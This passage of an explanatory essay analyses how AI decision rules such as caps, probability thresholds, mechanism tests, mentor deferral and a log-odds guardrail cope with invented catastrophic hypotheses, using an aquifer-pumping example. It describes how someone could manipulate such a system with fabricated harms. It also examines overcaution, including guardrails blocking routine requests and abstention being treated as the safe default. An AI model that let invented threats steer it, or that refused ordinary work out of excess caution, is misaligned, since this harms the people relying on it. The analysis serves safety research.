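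Hanson's reason doesn't cover H4 anyway. A leverage penalty depends on how many people an action affects, but H4's loss of 10¹² represents how much slow pumping matters. Its inventor could claim that the whole loss falls on a single sacred spring, and then there would be no affected people on which to base the penalty.

A penalty on computation has a similar problem. Yudkowsky considered giving lower priors to hypotheses that need a lot of time or memory to compute, which would make simulated populations of 3^^^^3 people very improbable. But the same prior would favour the theory that galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop, because that universe takes less memory to compute than one with real galaxies. He called the penalty a hack that solves the problem and asked whether it was true.

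A better justification is the claimant's motive. Bostrom's Pascal gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the contents of the wallet, but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much, since he doubts the man has the money. Someone who invents a threat to block slow pumping has a strong reason to exaggerate it, so the size of the loss she claims is weak evidence about the aquifer. A hydrologist whose model produces a loss of 1000 has no such motive, unless her pay depends on the size of the loss. This kind of penalty separates H4 from H3 by evidence about where each claim came from.

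The penalty on larger claimed losses still has to be steep enough to offset their size. If each extra zero in the claimed loss makes the claim only five times less credible, the product of loss and probability doubles with every zero, and ten more zeros multiply it by about a thousand. De Blanc's theorem also shows that, if his other assumptions hold, a penalty can make expected values converge only if it pushes some probabilities below every lower bound that a program could calculate.

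### Asking whether the danger is a real possibility

The defences so far deal with the numbers attached to a claim. Supporters of the precautionary principle usually ask for evidence before they consider how bad the harm would be. Under the version in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021), a greater possible catastrophe needs less evidence to justify precaution, as it does under a stakes-scaled threshold, but only once the danger has met a minimum standard of plausibility. That standard has lexical priority, so claiming a larger loss can't help H4's inventor meet it.

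Hopster's example is the belief that 5G telephone networks seriously damage health. If severity alone could lower the standard for admitting a hypothesis, the alleged harm would be grave enough to justify precautions. On his account, severity is irrelevant here because the fears have no credible scientific basis.

He lists several things that help to show whether a climate danger is a real possibility:

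- whether scientists understand the mechanism well
- whether independent lines of evidence support it
- how far experts agree, and how good that agreement is
- whether the system is one in which to expect surprises
- whether anything similar has happened before

H3 does well on this list if other districts have pumped their aquifers dry and hydrologists can explain how. The only support for H4 is that its inventor stated it.

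However, H3 is a hypothesis about value, and hydrology can establish only that fast pumping would do lasting damage. Evidence that the damage matters greatly has to come from people, for example from laws that protect aquifers or the regrets of districts that lost one. A value hypothesis might also need something like a mechanism, meaning a reason that connects the harm to things people recognisably care about. H3 has one, because people need water for longer than a season. But requiring such a reason favours familiar values over new ones, and a system that applied this test in the past might have dismissed early concern for animals.

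Because evidence varies in strength, the system has to combine its estimate of a danger with its confidence in that estimate. Suppose a model gives a 0.02 probability that the damage is both permanent and grave, and the system assigns a 0.15 probability to the model being sound. Multiplying the two gives 0.003, if we ignore what might happen when the model is wrong. J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson object that less trust in the model then leads to less precaution, although uncertainty about a danger should make us more careful because things could turn out worse.

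Hopster replies that this is true only until we have settled on the worst realistic outcome. After that, weaker evidence for the outcome is a reason for less precaution. This prevents an inventor from using the system's ignorance about H4 as a reason to admit it. But the reply works only if we can already tell which outcomes are realistic, which is much of what the test was supposed to establish.

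*Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (Rendall, 2017), an early draft on climate policy, argues mainly from mechanism. There is good theory and evidence that higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. For most other actions, people can invent a story that ends in catastrophe, but they have no more reason to fear acting than doing nothing. Rendall would therefore reserve this kind of precaution for a small number of truly apocalyptic risks.

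A story can contain a real mechanism and still be useless as a warning. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a man in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. He appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long future and to the tiny chance that any everyday action could change it. These claims are less far-fetched than magic powers, so a test for far-fetched claims may admit them. To make his case, he would need evidence that buying the pint makes a good future more likely than refusing does.

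### Dangers without a precedent

These tests could also exclude a real danger that nobody has seen before, depending on the kind of evidence they require. In 1974, chemists explained how chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, but scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985. The chemists' warning would have passed a rule that required a mechanism but failed one that required a precedent. Doctors linked the drug thalidomide to birth defects in 1961, decades before anyone could explain how it caused them, so a rule that required a mechanism would have rejected their warning. A sensible test would accept either a mechanism or an observed effect.

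Claims that have neither are harder. In *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?*, the blogger XiXiDu (2014) discusses the suggestion that cooling something to nearly absolute zero might destroy the world. He offers three features that might make such claims resemble a mugging: informed people arrive at wildly different probabilities, sceptics must disprove something almost impossible to disprove, and there is little or no direct evidence. One commenter replied that physicists had already made smaller objects much colder, so the danger would have to exist and also depend on size, as nuclear fission does. A near precedent like this can make a new danger much less plausible without anyone running the risk.

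H3 also partly fits the description, since the farmers' ratings can't disprove it. A rule that rejected every claim the available data can't refute would exclude it. But the system could ask the farmers about a depleted aquifer, so the criterion should be whether a test is possible, even if no one has run it yet.

The tests will still miss a real danger that is new, unexplained and unsafe to test. No rule based on evidence can be used to identify it in advance, because nothing yet distinguishes it from H4.

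### Ignoring very small probabilities

A de minimis threshold is simpler. The system ignores any hypothesis with a probability below, say, one in a million and applies the product rule to the rest. This keeps H3 and excludes H4, however large a loss H4's inventor claims. It also removes the problem in de Blanc's theorem, because at most a million competing hypotheses can each have a probability of at least one in a million, and a finite set always has a worst member.

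Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have both defended ignoring small probabilities in general. Monton argues that someone who keeps accepting long shots because of their high expected value will very probably end up worse off, and has only one life in which a rare win could make up for the losses. This is a reason for people to ignore remote gains, but it is less convincing for a system that makes millions of decisions or runs in thousands of copies, because some of the remote possibilities will then happen.

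Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, argue that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include a probability threshold below which risks are ignored. In their view, such a threshold either leads people to ignore risks that nobody should ignore, including the certain death of a person, or is unusable for people with limited time and information. If a machine kills one person at random out of a billion, someone is certain to die, but each person's risk is only one in a billion. Applying the threshold to each risk separately would mean ignoring them all. Avoiding this requires adding up every risk that belongs together, which may be more than a real decision-maker can manage.

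In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) consider two ways of applying the threshold, locally and globally, and find problems with both. They were answering Aven and Seif, who had defended the principle as useful for handling risk in practice. The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since a rule can be useful in most cases and still be wrong as a general theory.

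Petra Kosonen raises a related problem for groups. Suppose a billion people could each launch a missile at an approaching asteroid, and each missile would reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If everyone ignores such small probabilities, nobody launches, although together the missiles would be well worth their cost.

A threshold also discards information that could break ties. If two pumps are equally good except that one has a one-in-ten-million chance of ruining the aquifer, the system treats them as equal. The remedy is to consult the ignored possibilities when the options are otherwise tied, but an invented hypothesis could then decide those cases.

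The threshold is also hard to set. One in a million would be far too high for aviation, where the limit for each catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers can work with such a small number because they have tests, failure records and an understanding of the parts. H4 was also given a probability of one in a billion, but only because somebody had to write something down, and one in a trillion would have been just as defensible. So the better reason to ignore H4 is that its probability isn't based on anything. A threshold that depended on how well the evidence supports a probability would keep the aviation risk and drop H4, but the designer would again have to judge evidence.

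### The choice between timidity and recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas show that every policy on remote possibilities has a serious drawback. In their story, you are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks like an improvement because it multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working. It fails, and you die that night.

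They prove that any theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of these properties:

- **Recklessness**: for any certain benefit and any tiny probability, some finite prize is so large that the gamble is better.
- **Timidity**: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, can make up for a very slight fall in its probability.
- **Non-transitivity**: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

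If a theory isn't timid, a large enough increase in the prize can more than make up for any small drop in the probability of winning. Repeating this trade gives a series of lottery tickets, each better than the one before. If the theory is also transitive, the last ticket, which offers a tiny chance of an enormous prize, is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

The same argument applies to harms. An agent that maximises expected value without a cap is reckless. With H4 on its list, it would rather accept a certain loss of 900, nearly as bad as a ruined aquifer under H3, than pump slowly at an expected loss of 992. A cap or a de minimis threshold makes the agent timid. With a threshold of one in a million, the agent prefers a 0.9-in-a-million chance of losing any amount, however large, to a 1.1-in-a-million chance of losing 1000. The near-ties in the discussion of precautionary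 tiebreaks were non-transitive.

Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments are especially strong against timidity about harms. For an admission rule, though, timidity seems the better choice, because anyone can manipulate a reckless system by making up a large enough harm. Timidity does damage when the system has to choose among harms beyond the cap or possibilities below the threshold, which should rarely happen.

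They also warn that if an agent averages over several value hypotheses by expected utility, any confidence at all in a reckless one makes the whole agent reckless. A designer therefore has to apply the cap to every hypothesis. Adding one on which harms are bounded isn't enough, even if it is given a high probability.

### Ten thousand small hypotheses

A threshold can also fail when a single danger appears in many versions. Suppose there are ten thousand hypotheses on which fast pumping does grave and lasting harm. Each concerns a different well or stretch of wetland, and each has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷. All of them fall below the threshold of 10⁻⁶, so the system ignores the lot. But together they have a probability of

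10,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁷ = 0.005

which is more than the 0.003 for H3. If each predicts a loss of 1000, the separate products are only 0.0005, while the combined product is 5.

Splitting H3 into three or four parts caused the same trouble for the product rule, and the remedy was to add up hypotheses that count against an action for similar reasons. Deciding which reasons are similar is difficult. If the system groups hypotheses too narrowly, every danger falls below the threshold. Kosonen points out that the simplest form of ignoring small probabilities has this defect, because a fine enough description makes any outcome improbable. If the system groups them too broadly, H4 is credited with the probability of milder hypotheses. A group for "anything bad about slow pumping" would include the hypothesis that the noise is a slight nuisance (probability 0.004). Multiplying that probability by H4's loss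 of 10¹² gives four billion.

The system can avoid both mistakes by grouping hypotheses according to the size of the loss. For each action a and each loss L, it adds up the probabilities of all hypotheses on which the action does at least that much harm:

tail(a, L) = Σ P(H), over every H with V_H(a) ≤ −L

The system considers a loss only if this total is at least one in a million. For fast pumping and a loss of 1000, the ten thousand small hypotheses alone contribute 0.005. For slow pumping and a loss of 10¹², the total is one in a billion, so the system ignores that loss. The nuisance doesn't add to this total because its loss is only 1. Splitting a hypothesis into parts doesn't change the total, since the parts add up to the whole. This rule is equivalent to value-at-risk with a coverage of 0.999999, and Kosonen discusses a similar approach called tail discounting. A designer who combines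 the rule with maximin should count only grave losses. Otherwise the nuisance would set the worst case for slow pumping and the system would wait.

Adding up probabilities also lets an inventor inflate a hypothesis's probability by submitting many versions of it. If the system gives every new hypothesis a probability of at least 5 × 10⁻⁷ as a precaution, ten thousand versions of H4 add up to 0.005. To prevent this, the system should first estimate the probability that slow pumping is catastrophic in any way, then divide that probability among the versions. If the total is one in a billion, each of the ten thousand versions gets 10⁻¹³. Submitting more versions would then leave the total unchanged, though real evidence for one of them could still raise it.

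### When the probability itself is wrong

All the numerical defences depend on the system giving H4 a tiny enough probability, which a learned model might not do. Very small probabilities are hard to estimate, and a fluent description of a disaster could easily lead a language model to assign it a probability as high as one in ten thousand.

The table compares three defences on H3, H4, and three further cases. The first is H4 with its probability overestimated in this way. The second is an earthquake that fast pumping could set off through a process geologists understand, with a probability of one in ten million and a loss of a billion. The third is an unexplained illness that has twice followed fast pumping elsewhere. The table applies each defence together with the product rule at k = 1.

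| Hypothesis | Probability | Loss | Cap of 10⁶ | Threshold of 10⁻⁶ | Known mechanism required |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| H3 | 0.003 | 1000 | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| H4 | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹² | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| H4, overestimated | 10⁻⁴ | 10¹² | Admits | Admits | Excludes |
| Earthquake | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁹ | Excludes | Excludes | Admits |
| Unexplained illness | 0.002 | 1000 | Admits | Admits | Excludes |

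The cap and the threshold give the same result in every row. Both separate H3 from H4 only because the designer chose a number that falls between them, and neither rule depends on why anyone believes either hypothesis. A penalty for large claims is also stipulated if it is only a formula, but it can rest on evidence if the system has information about who gains from the claim. Adding up related hypotheses doesn't distinguish real dangers from invented ones, but it keeps the other rules from missing a danger that is split across many hypotheses.

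Requiring a mechanism separates H3 from H4 by evidence, and it still works when the probability is wrong. It fails only on the illness, which the system could admit by accepting an observed effect in place of a mechanism. But once the inventor learns that the system requires a mechanism or an observation, she will make one up, so the system has to check her claim against records she doesn't control, such as measurements from other aquifers.

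## Catastrophes on every side of a choice, and fallback actions

Checks on an inventor's claims will sometimes fail, and the system may then admit H4 (the invented catastrophe for slow pumping), H5 (the one for waiting), or both. The table gives each action's lowest worth across the admitted hypotheses and the action that maximin picks.

| Worst-case set | Pump fast | Pump slowly | Wait | Maximin picks |
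|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| H1, H2, H3 | −1000 | 6 | 0 | Slow pumping |
| The same with H4 | −1000 | −10¹² | 0 | Waiting |
| The same with H5 | −1000 | 6 | −10¹² | Slow pumping |
| The same with H4 and H5 | −1000 | −10¹² | −10¹² | Fast pumping |

H4 by itself makes the system wait, as before. H5 by itself changes nothing, because the system wasn't going to wait anyway. With both in the set, slow pumping and waiting have equally disastrous worst cases, and the −1000 that used to rule out fast pumping is now the best of the three minima. The system therefore pumps fast, even though that is the only action that is catastrophic under a credible hypothesis. H3 no longer protects the aquifer even though it is still in the set.

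Someone who wants fast pumping therefore doesn't have to discredit H3. For each alternative, she needs a story in which the loss is above 1000 and large enough for the story to be admitted. Her opponents could respond with H6, under which fast pumping loses 10¹². All three minima would then be equal, so maximin wouldn't favor any of the actions. If they claimed 2 × 10¹², fast pumping would come last and slow pumping would tie with waiting. In a contest like this, the system selects the action with the smallest claimed loss.

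Capping losses helps only if the cap is low enough. With a cap of a million, slow pumping and waiting would each have a minimum of −1,000,000, and fast pumping would still win. With a cap of 1000, the three actions would tie, and a tiebreak based on the average would pick slow pumping. But a cap that low treats any outcome worse than a ruined aquifer as equal to it.

### Sunstein's objection

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar complaint about human regulators in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle given earlier but objects to the strong form, which tells regulators to avoid anything that might do serious harm. Regulation can do serious harm too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal, and an agency that holds back a drug until it is sure about the side effects leaves patients untreated. Sunstein argues that the strong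 principle, taken literally, forbids acting, not acting and everything in between.

He explains the principle's appeal by psychology. People notice some dangers and overlook others, especially those that are hard to picture or that come from leaving things as they are. Their worst-case set is therefore small for bad reasons, but its small size happens to protect them from paralysis. A system that searches methodically for hypotheses would lose that protection.

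Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that a precaution must pass the same test as the activity it is meant to prevent. Each version of the precautionary principle specifies how much evidence of harm is required, how serious the harm must be and how to respond. Steel also requires proportionality, which has two parts. Consistency means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the consistent precaution with the fewest bad side effects. In the case of climate change, there is a scientifically plausible mechanism by which continued emissions could cause a catastrophe, but Steel finds none by which a sensible programme of cuts would.

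If the aquifer system requires a plausible mechanism, H3 counts against fast pumping, but nothing counts against slow pumping or waiting. Both of those are consistent, and slow pumping is more efficient because it supplies water. If the system requires only that a harm be conceivable, every action fails, including every precaution, which on Steel's account is a reason to demand more evidence.

This suggests that when every action is ruled out, the system could raise its evidence bar until at least one passes. If the bar is a probability, raising it above one in a billion removes H4 and H5 together and leaves H3. The procedure fails if the system has been persuaded to give the invented hypotheses, H4 and H5, a probability of 0.004 each. Raising the bar would then remove H3 first, since its probability is 0.003, and fast pumping would be the first action to pass.

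*A Core Precautionary Principle* (Stephen Gardiner, 2006) restricts maximin to situations that meet three conditions set out by the philosopher John Rawls. The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and faces unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. Gardiner adds that the outcomes considered must be realistic.

H4 and H5 fail the realism condition. Even if they passed it, maximin would not apply under Gardiner's other conditions, because with both hypotheses in the set it can guarantee no more than −1000, and the district cares a great deal about doing better than that. So maximin could not lead the system to ruin the aquifer by pumping fast. But Gardiner's conditions don't supply another rule to use instead, and neither reply settles a case with credible catastrophes on both sides, such as a dam that may burst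 if the system leaves a valve closed and may flood a village if the system opens the valve.

### Do opposed inventions cancel?

Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it prudent to believe in God. Critics replied that there are many possible gods, some of whom might punish people for believing in the wrong one. The "many gods" reply to invented catastrophes is that for every story in which acting leads to disaster, there is an equally unsupported one in which not acting does, so the two cancel.

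The invented catastrophes cancel out if the agent averages over hypotheses and has a matching catastrophe for each action. If H4, H5 and H6 each have a probability of one in a billion and a loss of 10¹², each action loses 1000 points of expected value. The expected values are then about −993.3 for fast pumping, −992.2 for slow pumping and −1000 for waiting. Slow pumping leads fast pumping by 1.12 points, the same margin as without the invented hypotheses. If H6 is left out, the catastrophes cancel only between slow pumping and waiting, and fast pumping leads by nearly 1000 points.

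The balance also has to be precise. If H4 were 0.12% more probable than H6, slow pumping would lose an extra 1.2 points and fast pumping would overtake it. If the claimed losses were ten times larger, a difference of 0.012% would be enough. Yudkowsky pointed out in *Pascal's Mugging* that unless the tiny probabilities cancel exactly, the remaining difference will dominate the decision. There is usually some difference, because the mugger has made his threat and nobody has made the opposite one.

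Taking a minimum doesn't add anything up, so H6 can't offset H4 and only gives fast pumping a terrible worst case too. The graded penalty has the same defect at ordinary settings. At β = 100, the three invented hypotheses give every action practically the same score, whether it yields a good season's water or none.

A designer could use the idea before building the set. For each alarming hypothesis, the system would swap the actions and check whether the evidence favours the original over the swapped version. "Waiting is a catastrophe" has as much support as "slow pumping is a catastrophe", so the system would drop both. "Slow pumping ruins the aquifer and fast pumping doesn't" is much less plausible than H3, so H3 would stay. This comparison could be more reliable than an absolute probability, because fluent wording that inflates the estimated probability of one version should inflate the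 other's too. It would not settle the dam case, where evidence supports both hypotheses.

### Deferring to a mentor

When no action looks acceptable, the system can hand over the decision. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has a mentor for this purpose, either a human or a policy that its designers already consider safe. Besides its posterior over world-models, the agent has a posterior over models of how the mentor behaves, which it updates whenever the mentor acts. At each step it does the following:

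- It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from its posteriors and calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
- It calculates Y, the worst-case value of its own best policy over the β set.
- It draws a positive random number, Z.

It defers if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

Values run from 0 to 1, and Z can, for example, be drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. With that choice, the agent defers with probability 0.1 if the mentor looks better by 0.2, and it defers more often as the mentor's apparent advantage grows.

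The other condition, Y = 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition, changes the outcome when there are catastrophes on every side. In their framework, the worst that any hypothesis can predict is zero reward forever. Suppose H3, H4 and H5 each predict this for their catastrophic action. With all three in the set, every action has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent asks the mentor. It doesn't pump fast, because H4 and H5 can't predict anything worse than H3 does. The proof of the precedent theorem also needs the zero condition, because a set containing many doomsday twins may leave the agent no policy with a positive worst case.

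But the condition requires a value of exactly zero. If H3 gave fast pumping a value of 0.01, Y would be 0.01 and the condition would not apply. If the mentor looked worth 0.8, the agent would defer with probability of about 0.4 and otherwise pump fast. A designer could replace zero with a small positive threshold, much as the *Golden Handcuffs* agent hands over control when its predicted value falls too low.

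Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is in the limit at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability of a query goes to zero. They assume that the agent's lists include the true world-model and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards never fall below some fixed positive number. The last assumption ensures that the zero condition holds only finitely often.

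The mentor's choices help explain why queries can become rare. He has to do something each season. The first time he pumps slowly and the rewards continue, H4 is refuted, and the first time he waits, H5 is. H3 survives if he never pumps fast. His demonstrations therefore refute invented objections to whatever a sensible person does, but leave the warning about what he avoids. This works only for catastrophes that would show up in the rewards. If an invented hypothesis says that slow pumping does a terrible but undetectable wrong, the mentor's slow pumping doesn't refute it. A hypothesis can also place the disaster in the thousandth season, and the theorem gives no date by which the agent will stop taking such hypotheses seriously.

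Both results describe only what happens in the limit. Query probabilities of 1/t and 1/√t at step t both go to zero, but over the first million steps the first produces about 14 queries and the second about 2,000. Cohen and Hutter would have liked finite bounds, but they point out that regret can't be bounded in general environments, because some contain traps from which no agent can recover. Their comparison with the mentor also starts from whatever situation the agent has reached, so it leaves out opportunities the agent has already lost.

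An agent that defers to a mentor can still outperform him. In one of their examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns ½. Whatever β is, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But another of their results shows that as β approaches 1, so does the probability that the agent never takes an action the mentor would never take, provided that a program can check this within the agent's computing limits. This helps if the mentor avoids fast pumping for good reasons, but if he would never open an emergency valve, the agent probably won't either.

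### Measuring harm against abstaining

A fallback can also serve as the baseline for measuring harm. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, use abstention in this way. Their design, from the nonprofit LawZero, centres on a predictor that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. Separate code uses the predictor as a guardrail. Before the system gives an answer or takes an action, the guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm with the risk of abstaining, and blocks the output if the excess is above a threshold. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of harm:

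excess(a) = ln[P(harm | a) ÷ (1 − P(harm | a))] − ln[P(harm | abstain) ÷ (1 − P(harm | abstain))]

Three invented cases show how this works with a threshold of 1:

| Case | Risk if the system abstains | Risk if it acts | Excess | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Routine request | 0.001 | 0.003 | 1.10 | Blocked |
| Danger either way | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | Allowed |
| Valve on a failing dam | 0.60 | 0.05 | −3.35 | Allowed |

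The dam case is the best argument for the baseline, because a guardrail with an absolute limit of 0.01 would block opening the valve, even though opening it cuts the risk from 60% to 5%. In the first two cases, however, the log-odds guardrail blocks an action that adds 0.2 percentage points of risk and allows one that adds 20, because log-odds measure relative change. A designer who cares about the number of people harmed would also want to limit the added probability.

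The baseline also reduces the effect of invented threats, provided the predictor gives them tiny enough probabilities. If slow pumping and waiting both carry an ordinary risk of 0.001, H4 raises the excess for slow pumping by only about a millionth, and an equally probable H5 cancels that increase. When the baseline risk is extremely low, however, a small absolute change can produce a large excess. If waiting carried a risk of one in a trillion and H4 raised the risk of slow pumping to one in a billion, the excess would be 6.9, and the guardrail would block slow pumping.

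Bengio and colleagues note that withholding an answer can trigger a safe fallback policy. This requires a safe fallback to exist, and in the dam case doing nothing isn't safe. Allowing the system to open the valve also doesn't ensure that it will. The paper's safety result concerns predictors that would add too much harm, measured in the same log-odds, if someone deployed them behind the guardrail. It doesn't limit the harm caused by abstaining. A predictor that overstated every risk and made the system abstain every time would add no harm by this measure, however many dams failed. Bengio and colleagues argue separately that training brings the predictor's estimates close to the Bayesian posterior, and that argument would have to rule out such a predictor.

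Their safety argument also doesn't cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states this limit more plainly, and adds that the argument doesn't by itself cover larger systems that use the predictor to act. If the predictor honestly overestimates the danger of opening the valve and the dam then bursts, the argument doesn't cover that mistake.

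### A shortcut and a detour

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, October 2026) simulates a car that has to cross a small grid by either a risky direct route or a safe detour. The direct route takes eight steps and passes through three hazard cells, each with a 0.1 chance of a crash, so the car crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The detour takes 26 steps. Each step subtracts 1 point, a crash subtracts 8 and ends the drive, and reaching the goal adds 40. The direct route scores 20.4 points on average, and the detour always scores 14.

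The planners don't know the crash probabilities. They have records of 1,000 visits to each ordinary cell, all without a crash, and of between 1 and 50 visits to each hazard cell. The researchers compare three ways of using these records:

| Planner | Crash probabilities it uses | What it optimises | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | Recorded frequencies | Expected reward | Crashes in about 27% of drives |
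| Risk-averse | Recorded frequencies | Average of the worst tenth of outcomes | Drives into the hazard while it has few records of it |
| Worst-case | Every probability that fits the records well enough | The same average, under the worst of those probabilities | Never crashes |

The worst-case planner decides which probabilities fit well enough by Alpha Cut, the relative cutoff that Peden and colleagues examined, with α set at 0.15. After k visits without a crash, the highest admissible crash probability is

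1 − 0.15^(1/k)

which is 0.85 after one visit, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. The risk-averse planner sees no danger in a cell with no recorded crash, because the recorded frequency is zero. The worst-case planner treats the same lack of records as a reason to stay away, and takes the detour at every number of hazard visits in the test. Each setting covers 150 simulated datasets, with 1,000 drives for each.

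On a larger map, the direct route crashes 13.5% of the time and is worth 169.4 points against 164 for the detour. The risk-averse planner becomes safe only at 167 visits per hazard cell. With 90 visits, it still crosses the hazard in 73% of the simulated datasets. The worst-case planner is again safe throughout.

The planner needs evidence about the detour too. Each of its ordinary cells could have a crash probability of up to 0.0019 after 1,000 clean visits, which adds up to a worst-case risk of 4.6% over the 25 cells before the goal. Löhr and colleagues point out that the planner prefers the detour only if these cells have been visited often enough. They didn't test this, because the ordinary cells had 1,000 visits in every run on the small map.

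With 100 visits, the worst-case risk on the detour would be 1 − 0.15^(25/100), or about 38%, so crashes would fill the worst tenth of outcomes. A crash near the end of the detour leaves the car at −32, because it has already taken so many penalized steps, while a crash on the direct route leaves it at −14 at worst. The planner would therefore take the direct route, through the real hazard. As with H4 and H5, too little evidence about the safe option makes it look worse than the dangerous one, although here no one has invented a catastrophe.

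### Measuring over-caution

The worst-case planner never crashes, but it earns less reward. On the small map it loses 6.4 points per drive, nearly a third of the direct route's average reward. Since it avoids 0.271 crashes per drive, it loses about 24 points for each crash avoided. On the larger map it loses 5.4 points per drive, or about 40 per crash avoided. The reward already includes a penalty for crashes, so the detour is worthwhile only if a crash is worse than that penalty implies by at least these amounts, as a crash that injures someone surely is.

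This loss comes from caution about a real danger. Over-caution in the stricter sense is what the agent loses when the danger is false, and the grid can't measure that because every hazard cell really is hazardous. A fuller test would include unfamiliar but safe cells and record how long the planner avoids them and how much reward it loses as a result.

An agent that can ask for help may give up very little reward and still be over-cautious, because the mentor does the extra work. A test should therefore count queries as well. The total number of queries and the share that changed what the agent did both matter more than the query rate at the end. With H4 and H5 in the set, a query that leads to slow pumping instead of fast pumping is worth 1.12 points of expected value. If the mentor's time is worth more than that, the district would do better on average without the query. The test should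 also measure delay, since a mentor who replies in an hour is no help if the dam fails in ten minutes.

Harm from not acting is the easiest kind of harm to leave out. In the bandit experiment, a guardrail could reject every arm and end the episode without hurting anyone. Löhr and colleagues include a simulation in which doing nothing is dangerous. A system decides whether to send patients home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. Sending home a patient with sepsis carries the highest penalty, 20, while admitting a healthy patient carries a penalty of 8.

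With 55% of patients healthy, 25% with flu and 20% with sepsis, sending everyone home has an average loss of 5.0, slightly lower than the 5.8 for admitting everyone to intensive care. But in the worst tenth of cases, the loss per patient is 20 if everyone goes home and 8 if everyone is admitted. A designer who assumed that doing nothing was the safe fallback would send every septic patient home.

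The paper's method does better than either. It widens its range of probabilities for patients who resemble few in the training data, then plans against the worst of that range. Its average cost was higher, at 1.97 against 1.63 for a system that minimised expected cost using its best estimates, but it lowered the average cost of the worst cases from 10.2 to 6.7. Two other cautious methods also reduced the worst costs, but at roughly three times the average cost, because they admitted nearly everyone. The paper's method lost its advantage over the rival method that also used a range of probabilities when the training data contained 30 patients from the rare group with sepsis instead of 6.

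Even this test measures only part of the harm that excessive caution can do. The simulation assigns a loss of 8 for each healthy patient in intensive care, however many there are. In a real hospital, the beds would run out and the next patient with sepsis would go without one.
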